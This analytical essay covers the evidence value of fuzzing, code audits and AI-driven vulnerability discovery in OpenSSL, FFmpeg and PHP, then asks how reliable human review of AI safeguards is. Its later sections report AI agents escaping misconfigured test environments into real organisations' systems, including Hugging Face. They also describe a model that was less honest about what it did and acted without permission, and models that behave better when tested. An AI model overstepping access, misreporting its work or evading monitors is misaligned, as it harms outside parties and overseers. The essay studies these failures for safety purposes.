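A simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate without counting paths at all. Suppose a fuzzer runs at 3,200 tests a second for three weeks, as Drake's did on Stagefright, but finds no failures. It will have tried this many inputs:

21 days × 86,400 seconds × 3,200 = 5,806,080,000

Suppose also that each input has the same small chance *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* inputs pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get a 95 percent upper limit, we find the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5 percent likely:

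(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n* ≈ 3 / 5,806,080,000 ≈ 5 in 10 billion

A fuzzer that hits a failure about once a week on average has a 5 percent chance of running for three weeks without one. If the true rate were any higher, the chance would be smaller, and three clean weeks would be surprising.

This would make the program very safe if users sent it the same mixture of inputs as the fuzzer, but an attacker studies the code and chooses one input. Suppose a flaw appears only if eight bytes have exactly the right values, and the program gives the fuzzer no hint when some of them are right. Random bytes match about once in 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, or once in 18 billion billion. The fuzzer's failure rate is far below the limit, but an attacker who has read the code can trigger the flaw on the first attempt.

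The earlier formula for a clean review also works for a clean fuzzing run, where the catch rate is the fuzzer's chance of finding the flaw. The table again assumes a 50 percent chance, before the run, that the code has the flaw.

| How often the fuzzer's inputs trigger the flaw | Chance that 5.8 billion inputs find it | Chance of the flaw after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.7% | 0.3% |
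| 1 in 10 billion | 44% | 36% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.6% | 49.9% |
| 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> | Practically zero | 50% |

A clean run is therefore excellent evidence against flaws that the fuzzer hits easily, but almost no evidence against the rest. The libwebp flaw belongs near the bottom of the table, as does any flaw in code that the harness never calls. The limit also applies only to failures that the oracle detects.

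*p* is not constant either, because AFL keeps changing its inputs. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises this objection to the ecological method. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two independent samples and counting the fish caught both times. But a fuzzer's results are not independent, and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. The paper concludes that 300 clean hours provide little or no evidence about the flaws that remain.

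That goes too far for flaws the fuzzer would hit often, but it is right about the total. Böhme largely accepts the limitation, noting that his claims hold only for inputs AFL can generate from its seeds and mutations. His method estimates what the same fuzzer would find if it kept running, but a software owner wants to know what anyone could find by any means.

### The cost of going further

Running the same fuzzer on more machines is the obvious way to lower the limit. Böhme and Falk tested this in *Fuzzing* (2020), using over four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time, but finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grew exponentially.

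In one thought experiment, Google has been fuzzing on 25,000 machines and has found nothing new for a month. It then uses 2.5 million machines and finds five critical flaws in the next month. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. At that rate, each additional flaw found in a month requires about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before.

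The evidence for this law is more modest than the example. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the times in recorded runs, so that 64 minutes on one machine counted as one minute on 64. Their vulnerability counts came from 25 programs with known flaws and simulated campaigns of one or eight minutes, far shorter than a month. However, the results for code coverage followed the same pattern across many more programs.

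If the law holds, defenders who fuzz first have a large advantage over attackers who use the same fuzzer in the same way, but not over attackers who write a different harness, because bugs are easy to find again in newly reached code. Google's language model found 26 vulnerabilities by writing new harnesses, after hundreds of thousands of hours of ordinary fuzzing had missed them. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year.

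The expense of fuzzing includes people's work as well as machines and electricity. Microsoft counts sorting crashes, reporting bugs and fixing them. GitHub adds monitoring coverage and writing new harnesses, which is hard to do for more than 1,300 projects.

### What would justify stopping

Microsoft says that, from a security standpoint, fuzzing should continue "indefinitely", but testers with limited budgets need a rule for when to stop. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a run reaches fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. Lee and Böhme would stop once the estimated chance of a discovery falls below a chosen threshold. Meeting either rule can show that a particular set-up is no longer worth running, but it is not a reason to trust the code.

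To trust the code after a clean run, we would need to know that the set-up could have found the flaws that matter. A tester should confirm that the build works and check each harness's coverage separately, including whether the harness uses the data it decodes. GitHub's researcher aims to cover over 90 percent of lines before trying more advanced methods. The size and time limits should match what an attacker can send, and the oracle should detect wrong answers as well as crashes wherever the tester can find something to compare the output with.

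A clean result from a different fuzzing set-up is stronger evidence that few bugs remain than extra weeks with the old one. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes two related image programs that had already been widely fuzzed and audited. Böck had thought that ImageMagick, at least, had no trivial bugs left for a fuzzer to find. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues in each program within hours of its enrolment, and found more than 425 across the two.

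Testers could also measure the catch rate directly. Somebody outside the team could restore fixed flaws or plant new ones without telling the testers what they are. This would prevent the unconscious tuning that Zalewski objected to in Böck's Heartbleed experiment. The flaws should include some that need a very large input to trigger them, some that need several exact values, and some that cause no crash. If the fuzzer finds 19 out of 20 of one kind, a clean run is good evidence that the code has few others like them. If it misses most of another kind, more machines will probably not help much, and the money would be better spent on auditing that code or rewriting it in a safer language.

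## What AI systems have found in code already reviewed and fuzzed

An expert audit costs far more than a fuzzing run, which is one reason so few people paid for audits. Since 2025, AI systems that use language models to read source code have done some of this work cheaply. They have reported flaws in OpenSSL, in the video library FFmpeg and in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Reviewers or testers had already examined all three for years. They missed these flaws or, in one case, noticed a problem and left it alone, though the reasons are less clear.

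### How such a system works

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe one system in detail in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, then give the model a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code for possible flaws and runs the program to test whether they are real, repeating this as needed and sometimes adding debugging code. It then reports either that it found no bug or that it found one,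 with an input that demonstrates it. Another copy checks whether the reported bug is real and important enough to pursue. Human experts check the most serious reports before anyone sends them to the developers.

The model identifies possible flaws by reading the code, as a human auditor does, and usually confirms them with AddressSanitizer, as a fuzzer does. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 112 bugs in Firefox this way, and all were real. That record applies only to memory errors, the one kind of flaw a sanitizer can confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so their results are weak evidence of how well the model finds other flaws.

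A single discovery can also involve both reading code and fuzzing. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) credits Mythos Preview with finding a flaw in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders, but a fuzzed input for a fuzzing harness triggers it.

### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities and credited all of them to researchers at AISLE, a security company. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) described ten, and a fuller version (OpenSSL, 2026) added the other two. OpenSSL rated one flaw high in severity, one moderate and ten low.

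| Flaw | What OpenSSL did wrong | Could a sanitizer detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 (high) | Copied a value of any length from a message into a fixed-size buffer | Yes |
| CVE-2025-11187 (moderate) | Trusted a key length stated in a file, although the buffer held only 64 bytes | Yes |
| CVE-2025-66199 (low) | Set aside up to about 22 megabytes on the word of the other side | No |
| CVE-2025-15469 (low) | Signed only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and reported success | No |
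| CVE-2025-69418 (low) | Left the last 1 to 15 bytes of some messages unencrypted | No |
| Seven others (low) | Wrote outside a buffer or used an invalid memory address | Yes |

The first three flaws closely resemble Heartbleed, because in each case OpenSSL failed to check a length that came from outside. In the most serious one, OpenSSL copied the value before checking whether the message was authentic, so an attacker could reach the flaw without a key.

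A sanitizer could have detected nine of the twelve flaws if a fuzzer had produced the right inputs. Palo Alto Networks reported a very different mix for its own AI system, in which only 8 percent of the flaws were of kinds that suit fuzzers. But outsiders cannot check that figure, and the two systems examined different code and may have looked for different things, so it is too early to say what kinds of flaws AI systems find in general.

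AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* dates three of the twelve flaws to between 1998 and 2000, and traces one to SSLeay, OpenSSL's predecessor. OpenSSL listed only three of the twelve as present in version 1.0.2, the oldest it checked, so these are presumably the same three. All three had low severity. The high-severity flaw was absent from 1.0.2 and 1.1.1, so it probably arrived with version 3.0 and was much younger.

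Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE as saying that OpenSSL had already undergone millions of processor hours of fuzzing, as well as audits by several teams, including Google's. But that scrutiny was of the library as a whole, and most of the flaws were in its less prominent parts. OpenSSL called one of the affected protocols "not widely used" and another part of the code "legacy", and said that applications rarely accept one of the affected file types from untrusted sources. None of the twelve flaws affected the modules that go through official validation. These findings are compatible with the attention view, since the parts that experts had most reason to read may well have fewer flaws.

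AISLE's staff chose OpenSSL as a target and supervised the system, but the company says they did not do the searching. They reviewed the reports and repairs by hand, which the company says "only rarely changes anything". OpenSSL's developers had to confirm each flaw, and they wrote or helped write most of the repairs. Five of the repairs used patches that AISLE's system had proposed. AISLE does not give a cost.

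### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

A large share of the services that handle video files use FFmpeg to read and write them. Carlini and colleagues call it one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, and note that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format.

H.264 divides each frame of a video into slices, which are runs of small square blocks. To smooth the edge of a block, the decoder sometimes looks at the next block, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Each entry is two bytes, so it can hold a number up to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice here yet". But the counter that numbers the slices is four bytes and has no upper limit.

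An ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so none gets the number 65,535, which the decoder uses to mark positions where no block exists. An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which does get that number. When the decoder reaches a block in that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the neighbouring position beyond the edge, finds 65,535 and treats the position as a block in the same slice. It then writes outside its buffer.

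The use of 65,535 as a filler dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the vulnerability critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, which they think would be hard to turn into a working attack.

According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line does no harm until one frame contains tens of thousands of slices, and little in a coverage-guided fuzzer's feedback steers it toward such a frame. AFL, for example, groups all execution counts of 128 or more together, so it gives an input with 2,000 slices no more priority than one with 200.

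We also can't learn anything about human readers from the five million runs. Carlini and colleagues write that every person who reviewed the code missed the flaw too, but they do not say how many people had read that part of it or what those readers were looking for.

The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It also found other flaws, including some in the code for two newer video formats. The model worked without human help after the first prompt, but experts then had to check the flaws it reported.

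### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the name for two PHP flaws that became public on 21 October 2026. Both could let a stranger take over a web server, although the attacker usually needed to know which version of PHP it ran. Nearly every version since PHP 5.4 has at least one of them, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the first flaw. When PHP runs out of memory, it abandons its current task and jumps to its clean-up code, which treats any half-built data as complete. An attacker who controls the leftover bytes can exploit this, much as in one of Zalewski's Bash bugs. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes a similar second flaw, in which data from one request could survive after PHP had released the memory that held it, and a later request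 might then use that data.

A human developer had noticed signs of the first problem, the out-of-memory one, two years earlier. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which employs some of the language's developers, commissioned an outside security audit in 2024, and the developer came across the problem while fixing what the auditors had found. Nobody knew of a way to attack it, so other repairs came first. The developers then proposed several solutions but could not agree on one, and each risked breaking existing programs or causing new problems. The Foundation, which had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, later called this a structural failure.

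On 30 July 2026, OpenAI invited the security company Calif to a programme that gives people access to its models to look for flaws in open-source software. By 1 August, Calif's researcher Ryan Austin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find several ways to attack PHP. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz found its first PHP flaw on 19 August, using models from OpenAI and Google.

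The finders disagree about how much credit the models deserve. Wiz's co-founder says humans would probably never have found the flaws, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* (2026). In the same report, Calif's chief executive says people had known about this class of bug for decades but had dismissed it as too hard to exploit. The consultant Daniel Card, in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), says that "a human decided where to look" and built on a similar bug from 2004. Calif's more modest account seems more reliable, because Wiz sells security that relies on AI and found the flaws after Calif did.

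PHP2Shell is therefore poor evidence that readers could not see the problem, because somebody did see it. Nobody could show that it was urgent without a working attack, which the models mainly helped to build.

### What a search costs, and who checks the results

The price of a single successful run can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues also searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would succeed, and all of the roughly one thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that researchers at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to find an SQL injection in WordPress and turn it into full control of a website for about $25, a figure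 that calls for the same caution.

Even the larger figures are low compared with the cost of human work. OpenSSL's developers charged $250 an hour in 2014, so the $10,000 spent on FFmpeg would have bought 40 hours of their time. Mehta may have needed up to three weeks to find Heartbleed in a single library.

These prices exclude the cost of having people check the reports. Anthropic hired outside experts, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) records a larger disagreement, in which Claude rated an FFmpeg flaw critical and the outside firm rated it medium. The flaw caused a crash in all three test runs. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent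 of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

Projects that receive reports from strangers have a much harder time. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019. They ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written by AI. Only 5 percent of the submissions in 2025 described a real vulnerability. AISLE reported five genuine ones to the same project, so the quality of AI reports depends heavily on who runs the system and how carefully they check its output.

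Useful reports take time as well. Willison (2026), in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, quotes the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of that month's reports contained something worth investigating. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and late October, and also had to handle more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PostgreSQL database project released its yearly version two months late, in November, mainly because of AI-reported flaws.

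### What the systems missed

Lists of discoveries don't show what share of flaws a system catches, because they leave out the ones it missed. Forescout, another security company, tested its system on 82 known flaws. The system found 33, about 40 percent, and did worse on mistakes in logic and design than on other kinds. If it found the same share of unknown flaws, a clean report would lower a 50 percent chance of a flaw to about 37 percent.

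The true rate for new flaws could easily be lower, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of known flaws, which the model could reproduce without finding them in the code. Carlini and colleagues mostly stopped testing Mythos Preview on known flaws for this reason, and because the model had nearly reached the maximum score on their tests.

Repeated searches of the same software give some idea of how many flaws a single search misses. AISLE found three of the four flaws that OpenSSL announced in autumn 2025, then all twelve announced in January. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026) reports that it also found five of the seven announced in April, one of which Anthropic had found independently. The other two April flaws were not among AISLE's finds, and its earlier searches had presumably missed them too.

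FFmpeg shows the same pattern. In July, InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reported another 16-year-old flaw, which JFrog researchers had found with AI. In August, AISLE (2026) announced 21 more security issues in FFmpeg, and later that month one that had survived for 19 years. Anthropic was still keeping most of its discoveries private, so Mythos Preview may have found some of these first. AISLE, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, also claims to have found six flaws in curl after their systems had found none.

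People sometimes noticed what the systems or their operators had missed. Two weeks after the January announcement, Jan Lübbe of the German company Pengutronix told OpenSSL that the high-severity flaw also affected a second type of message. OpenSSL credits Wang Kenaz of the University of Illinois with the first report of another flaw, nine days before AISLE reported it and 13 days before Nvidia did. OpenSSL does not say how Kenaz found it, and he may have used an AI system too.

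Three parties found the same flaw within two weeks, which suggests that similar systems find similar flaws. If so, a second search with the same model adds less assurance than an independent search would, as with human reviewers.

### Was careful reading too expensive, or were readers not good enough?

These results have two possible explanations. The first is that careful reading was always effective, but nobody could afford enough of it. AI systems would then be doing roughly what Mehta did, but cheaply enough to make it reasonable to read the dull parts of OpenSSL as well. The second is that the models have some ability that human readers lack, so spending more on audits would not have exposed these flaws.

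Most of the OpenSSL flaws fit the first reading. Several were missing checks like those Mehta found in his audit. Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, independently reported the moderate flaw 33 days after AISLE did. AISLE concludes that manual review "faces significant limits", but the limits it lists are time, attention and the volume of code, and money could reduce all of them.

The FFmpeg flaw gives more support to the second reading. To spot it, a reader has to connect the size of a table entry, the value that fills the table and a counter with no limit, then imagine a video that no camera would produce. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw points to a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier methods. The OpenBSD flaw was stranger, because it depended on the program judging a number to be both below one limit and above a higher one, which could happen only because the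 comparison overflowed.

But any flaw that survives for 16 years is one that earlier readers missed. A new method can find such flaws and still miss most of what a good auditor would catch. In Forescout's test, the system failed to rediscover 49 flaws that somebody had already found. A person with enough time might also find the difficult flaws. On present evidence, cost explains more of the cases, and the argument for a difference in kind rests on a few impressive examples.

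Anthropic has also tried its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, so the code had at least been fuzzed. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two least severe of five categories and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in those two categories and took control of no programs. These results are good evidence that fuzzing misses many flaws, but no human auditors took part, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed.

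Adding fuzzers and models to the study of auditors proposed earlier could settle the matter. Each group would search the same libraries, with the same planted flaws, on the same budget. Three weeks of an auditor's time at $250 an hour comes to $30,000, about three times what the FFmpeg search cost. The planted flaws would have to be new, so that no model could have been trained on them, and some should involve permissions or design, which sanitizers don't help detect. The researchers would count false alarms and the hours people spent checking them.

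Afterwards, in the most informative part of the test, the researchers would take the flaws that only the models had found, show each auditor the function containing one, and allow a full day to look for it. They would give the fuzzing team a harness that reached the same function. If the auditors now found most of the flaws, they had lacked only the time to reach that code. If good auditors still missed them after being shown the right function, the second reading would be correct for flaws of that kind. Anthropic could supply realistic material for this test from the flaws it has not yet published, provided the auditors saw the code before the fixes were released.

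## How far do these cases bear on human review of AI safeguards?

AI systems can now search a program for flaws at modest cost, but people still decide whether an AI developer's safeguards are good enough. The flaws in OpenSSL, Bash and Android seem to give a reason to doubt those people, by an argument in four steps:

1. Capable reviewers passed seriously flawed code.
2. People approve AI safeguards largely by inspecting them.
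3. The causes that led reviewers to miss flaws in code also affect people who inspect AI safeguards.
4. Approval by inspection is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will hold when a person or an AI system searches for a way past it.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He criticises a policy that would require a company to argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if outside auditors are not convinced. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make such an argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to fall back on "unprincipled judgements" under heavy pressure to let work continue, so that companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". The code cases add a separate reason for doubt, because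 OpenSSL's developers missed a well-understood kind of mistake that a few lines of code could fix.

### What people inspect before they approve a safeguard

AI developers set their own safety requirements in advance, in written policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, these policies cover when to test a model and when to halt development because the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. Someone has to decide whether safeguards meet that standard. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee, while Google DeepMind has internal councils that review and approve its response plans, as *All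 the lab's AI safety plans* describes.

Reviewers of a test environment examine something closer to source code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network settings that cut the cluster off from the internet. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Reviewers at each stage consider test results for both the model and its safeguards.

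A safety case is meant to bring all this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

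According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the document covers alignment training (teaching the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the case, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the result, and each can veto the run.

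| What reviewers inspect | What they want to know | Nearest counterpart in the code cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Whether the company requires the right precautions | The heartbeat standard, which had the right rule |
| Code and settings of test environments | Whether a model can reach anything outside | OpenSSL's source code |
| Test results | How the model and its safeguards behaved when somebody tested them | The results of a fuzzing run |
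| Safety cases | Whether all the evidence adds up to an acceptable risk | No close one |

The heartbeat standard is a warning about written policies, because nobody could have learned from reading it that OpenSSL broke its rule.

People approve policies and safety cases largely by inspecting them, but this is less true of containment. OpenAI continuously red-teams its test environments by having teams of its strongest models attack them to find weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that such agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a common data compression tool. Reviewers who approve an environment after such a search rely on something closer to fuzzing than to Henson's reading of the heartbeat code.

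### Which causes of failure carry over

Henson was checking whether a new feature worked, and people who assess AI safeguards may also concentrate on intended behaviour. Drawing on his time as a doctoral student among safety researchers at the University of York, Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually consider harm from the intended use of a system rather than from adversarial use, and only under the conditions the system was designed for. This approach is a poor fit for a refusal policy, which a company needs because some users will try to get round it.

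OpenAI's dissents are a sensible remedy for this because they give one person the job of looking for failures. They could make approval much more informative if they work as well as the instruction to look for security flaws did in the experiment with volunteers, although the reviewers given that instruction still missed almost half of the flaws. So this cause also applies to human review of AI safeguards, but developers can weaken it with little effort.

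Missing precautions are harder for reviewers to catch. Someone reading the heartbeat code could follow a number from the network to the place where OpenSSL used it, but someone reading a safety case has nothing similar to lead them to a risk that its writers never considered. Long explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system whose safety they will argue for, and that if they draw it too narrowly, "some risks will never get addressed".

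The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, raises a related concern about OpenAI's guidelines. He continues to "worry about the enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of risks can look complete when it isn't. He also noticed that the list left out attempts at misbehaviour that something prevents or the model abandons, which he wanted OpenAI to count as incidents. He noticed this because he already had his own idea of what an incident was, and a reviewer without one might have found nothing wrong with the list.

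Companies may also watch the wrong places. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That is a reasonable use of limited effort, but auditors of OpenSSL probably did the same when they concentrated on its encryption routines, and Heartbleed was in a different part of the code.

Complexity makes some AI safeguards much harder to review than others. OpenSSL was hard to check, but each of its lines has a definite meaning that a reader can work out. OpenAI says safety cases are so difficult because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of AI capability. But OpenAI also now trains its frontier models under a rule that no training machine may connect to the internet, and a rule like that is fairly simple to state and check. As with Weimer's patch to Bash, the reviewer doesn't have to understand everything behind the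 barrier, but does have to make sure that the barrier has no gaps.

Shared assumptions may be the most serious cause, because adding reviewers does not help if they all believe the same false thing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had reached real organisations' systems from misconfigured test environments, in incidents dating back to April, and that neither it nor its testing partner had known of the misconfiguration. A second company's approval would therefore have added little to the first's.

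OpenAI's vetoes have the same weakness. If three leaders read one safety case, written by the team that wants to train the model, their reviews are not independent. The dissent helps only if its author checks the underlying evidence, because someone who works from the same safety case will probably accept the same factual errors.

Repairs that merely look right are also a risk for AI safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security measures for work with its most capable models, and kept much of that work paused until it could meet them. In September a research model still gained limited internet access through a configuration error, The Straits Times reports. It is unclear whether the error was in anything OpenAI had just changed, so this may not be a failed repair like the two in Stagefright. The same report gives a clearer reason for caution. The AI safety organisations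 METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Drake's patch to Stagefright also came with the assurance of someone who knew the code well, and it was faulty.

### What the history of the code supports

Critics of the argument can fairly object that the code got much less review than people claim, especially in Bash and Stagefright. The evidence that capable reviewers passed flawed code is mainly Henson's work on heartbeats, the two failed Stagefright repairs and the experiments with volunteers. It shows that competent people miss flaws in code they have read, but not that they generally do so after a long and careful search.

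This objection weakens the argument as a claim about human ability. It does less to restore trust in approvals, because an approval is also weak evidence if the reviewers had little time to read. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, had been out for less than a month when the company cancelled a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and thezvi complained that the release cycle had become too fast. A company could answer the objection by recording who read which parts of a safeguard, for how long, and what they were looking for. People still disagree about what Heartbleed proves because OpenSSL lacks such a record.

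Mehta's discovery of Heartbleed is more direct evidence in favour of human review, because he read the code and found a flaw that the project's own reviewer had missed. The pilot review by METR and Redwood is a possible parallel. Outsiders found weaknesses in systems that OpenAI was already using, though they may have relied partly on automated search.

OpenAI has since invited in more outsiders, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can inspect source code, saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, far more time than Mehta seems to have spent on Heartbleed. An assessment like this deserves considerably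 more trust than approval given at the end of a meeting.

But the assessors have a harder job than Mehta had, because he needed to find only one flaw and they have to judge whether serious flaws remain. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models might covertly work against their developers. Three of them are that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, and that models have not attempted it during internal use. One counterexample could disprove any of these three. If a search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed.

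Mehta could also read all of OpenSSL without working for the project or asking anyone. An equally skilled outsider needs an invitation to audit an AI company's test environment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mehta's success is therefore a reason to put more weight on an open-ended audit by outsiders, but it gives little reason to put more weight on an internal approval.

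### Where AI safeguards differ from code

A trained model's behaviour depends on an enormous collection of numbers that training adjusts, so there is no single faulty line for a reviewer to find. Nobody can read through the numbers to check whether the model will refuse a dangerous request. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, which is perhaps the nearest equivalent to reading the code. For now, reviewers have to judge a model mostly by how it behaves in tests.

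The comparison with Henson therefore fails for this kind of safeguard, but the conclusion is no more comforting. Reviewers who rely on test results, like testers after a clean fuzzing run, learn little about failures the tests were unlikely to provoke. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model designed for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

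Repairing a model is also less certain than repairing OpenSSL, where anyone could read the few lines that fixed Heartbleed. Further training may correct one kind of behaviour and make another worse. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, so test results can persuade people to withhold approval. This is good evidence that the company's review can catch some serious problems, but it doesn't show how many others the review misses.

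Another difference is that a failing AI safeguard often produces nothing as obvious as a crash. A model that leaves something out of its report may seem to be working normally, just as a server leaking memory through Heartbleed did. So someone has to specify what counts as a failure and build a monitor to detect it. This is easier for containment, where a connection to the outside is a clear sign of failure, than for honesty, where a monitor has to compare what a model reported with what it did.

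This objection applies to automated search as much as to inspection. A search may trigger a failure that nobody notices, so a safeguard that passes may still be flawed. AI models can also react to the test itself, whereas OpenSSL could not behave better for a fuzzer than for an attacker. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model behaves better when tested, even thousands of good results may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and people who read records of its ordinary use could find problems that tests miss.

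The objection most favourable to current practice is that a safeguard can fail without causing harm if another one holds. OpenAI says it now uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one. The September incident gives this some support. The containment failed, but the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

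OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring on records from July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitoring system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence because the people who built the system already knew what it had to find. Zalewski made the same point about Böck's rediscovery of Heartbleed. The builders had not known about the September error beforehand, so that detection should count for more.

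The layers help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose containment and monitoring each fail against one attack in five. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against one attack in 25, or 4 percent. Now suppose each layer still fails against one attack in five, but in one attack in ten a single mistaken assumption defeats both. If they otherwise fail independently, both fail against about 11 percent of attacks, nearly three times as many.

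Layers therefore make the argument less alarming about the whole system, since a weak approval of one safeguard need not mean a high risk of harm. But OpenAI evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient, and separate tests of containment and monitoring cannot settle that. Its reviewers would need tests in which one layer has already failed, preferably designed by people who did not build either layer and do not share the builders' assumptions about how they work.
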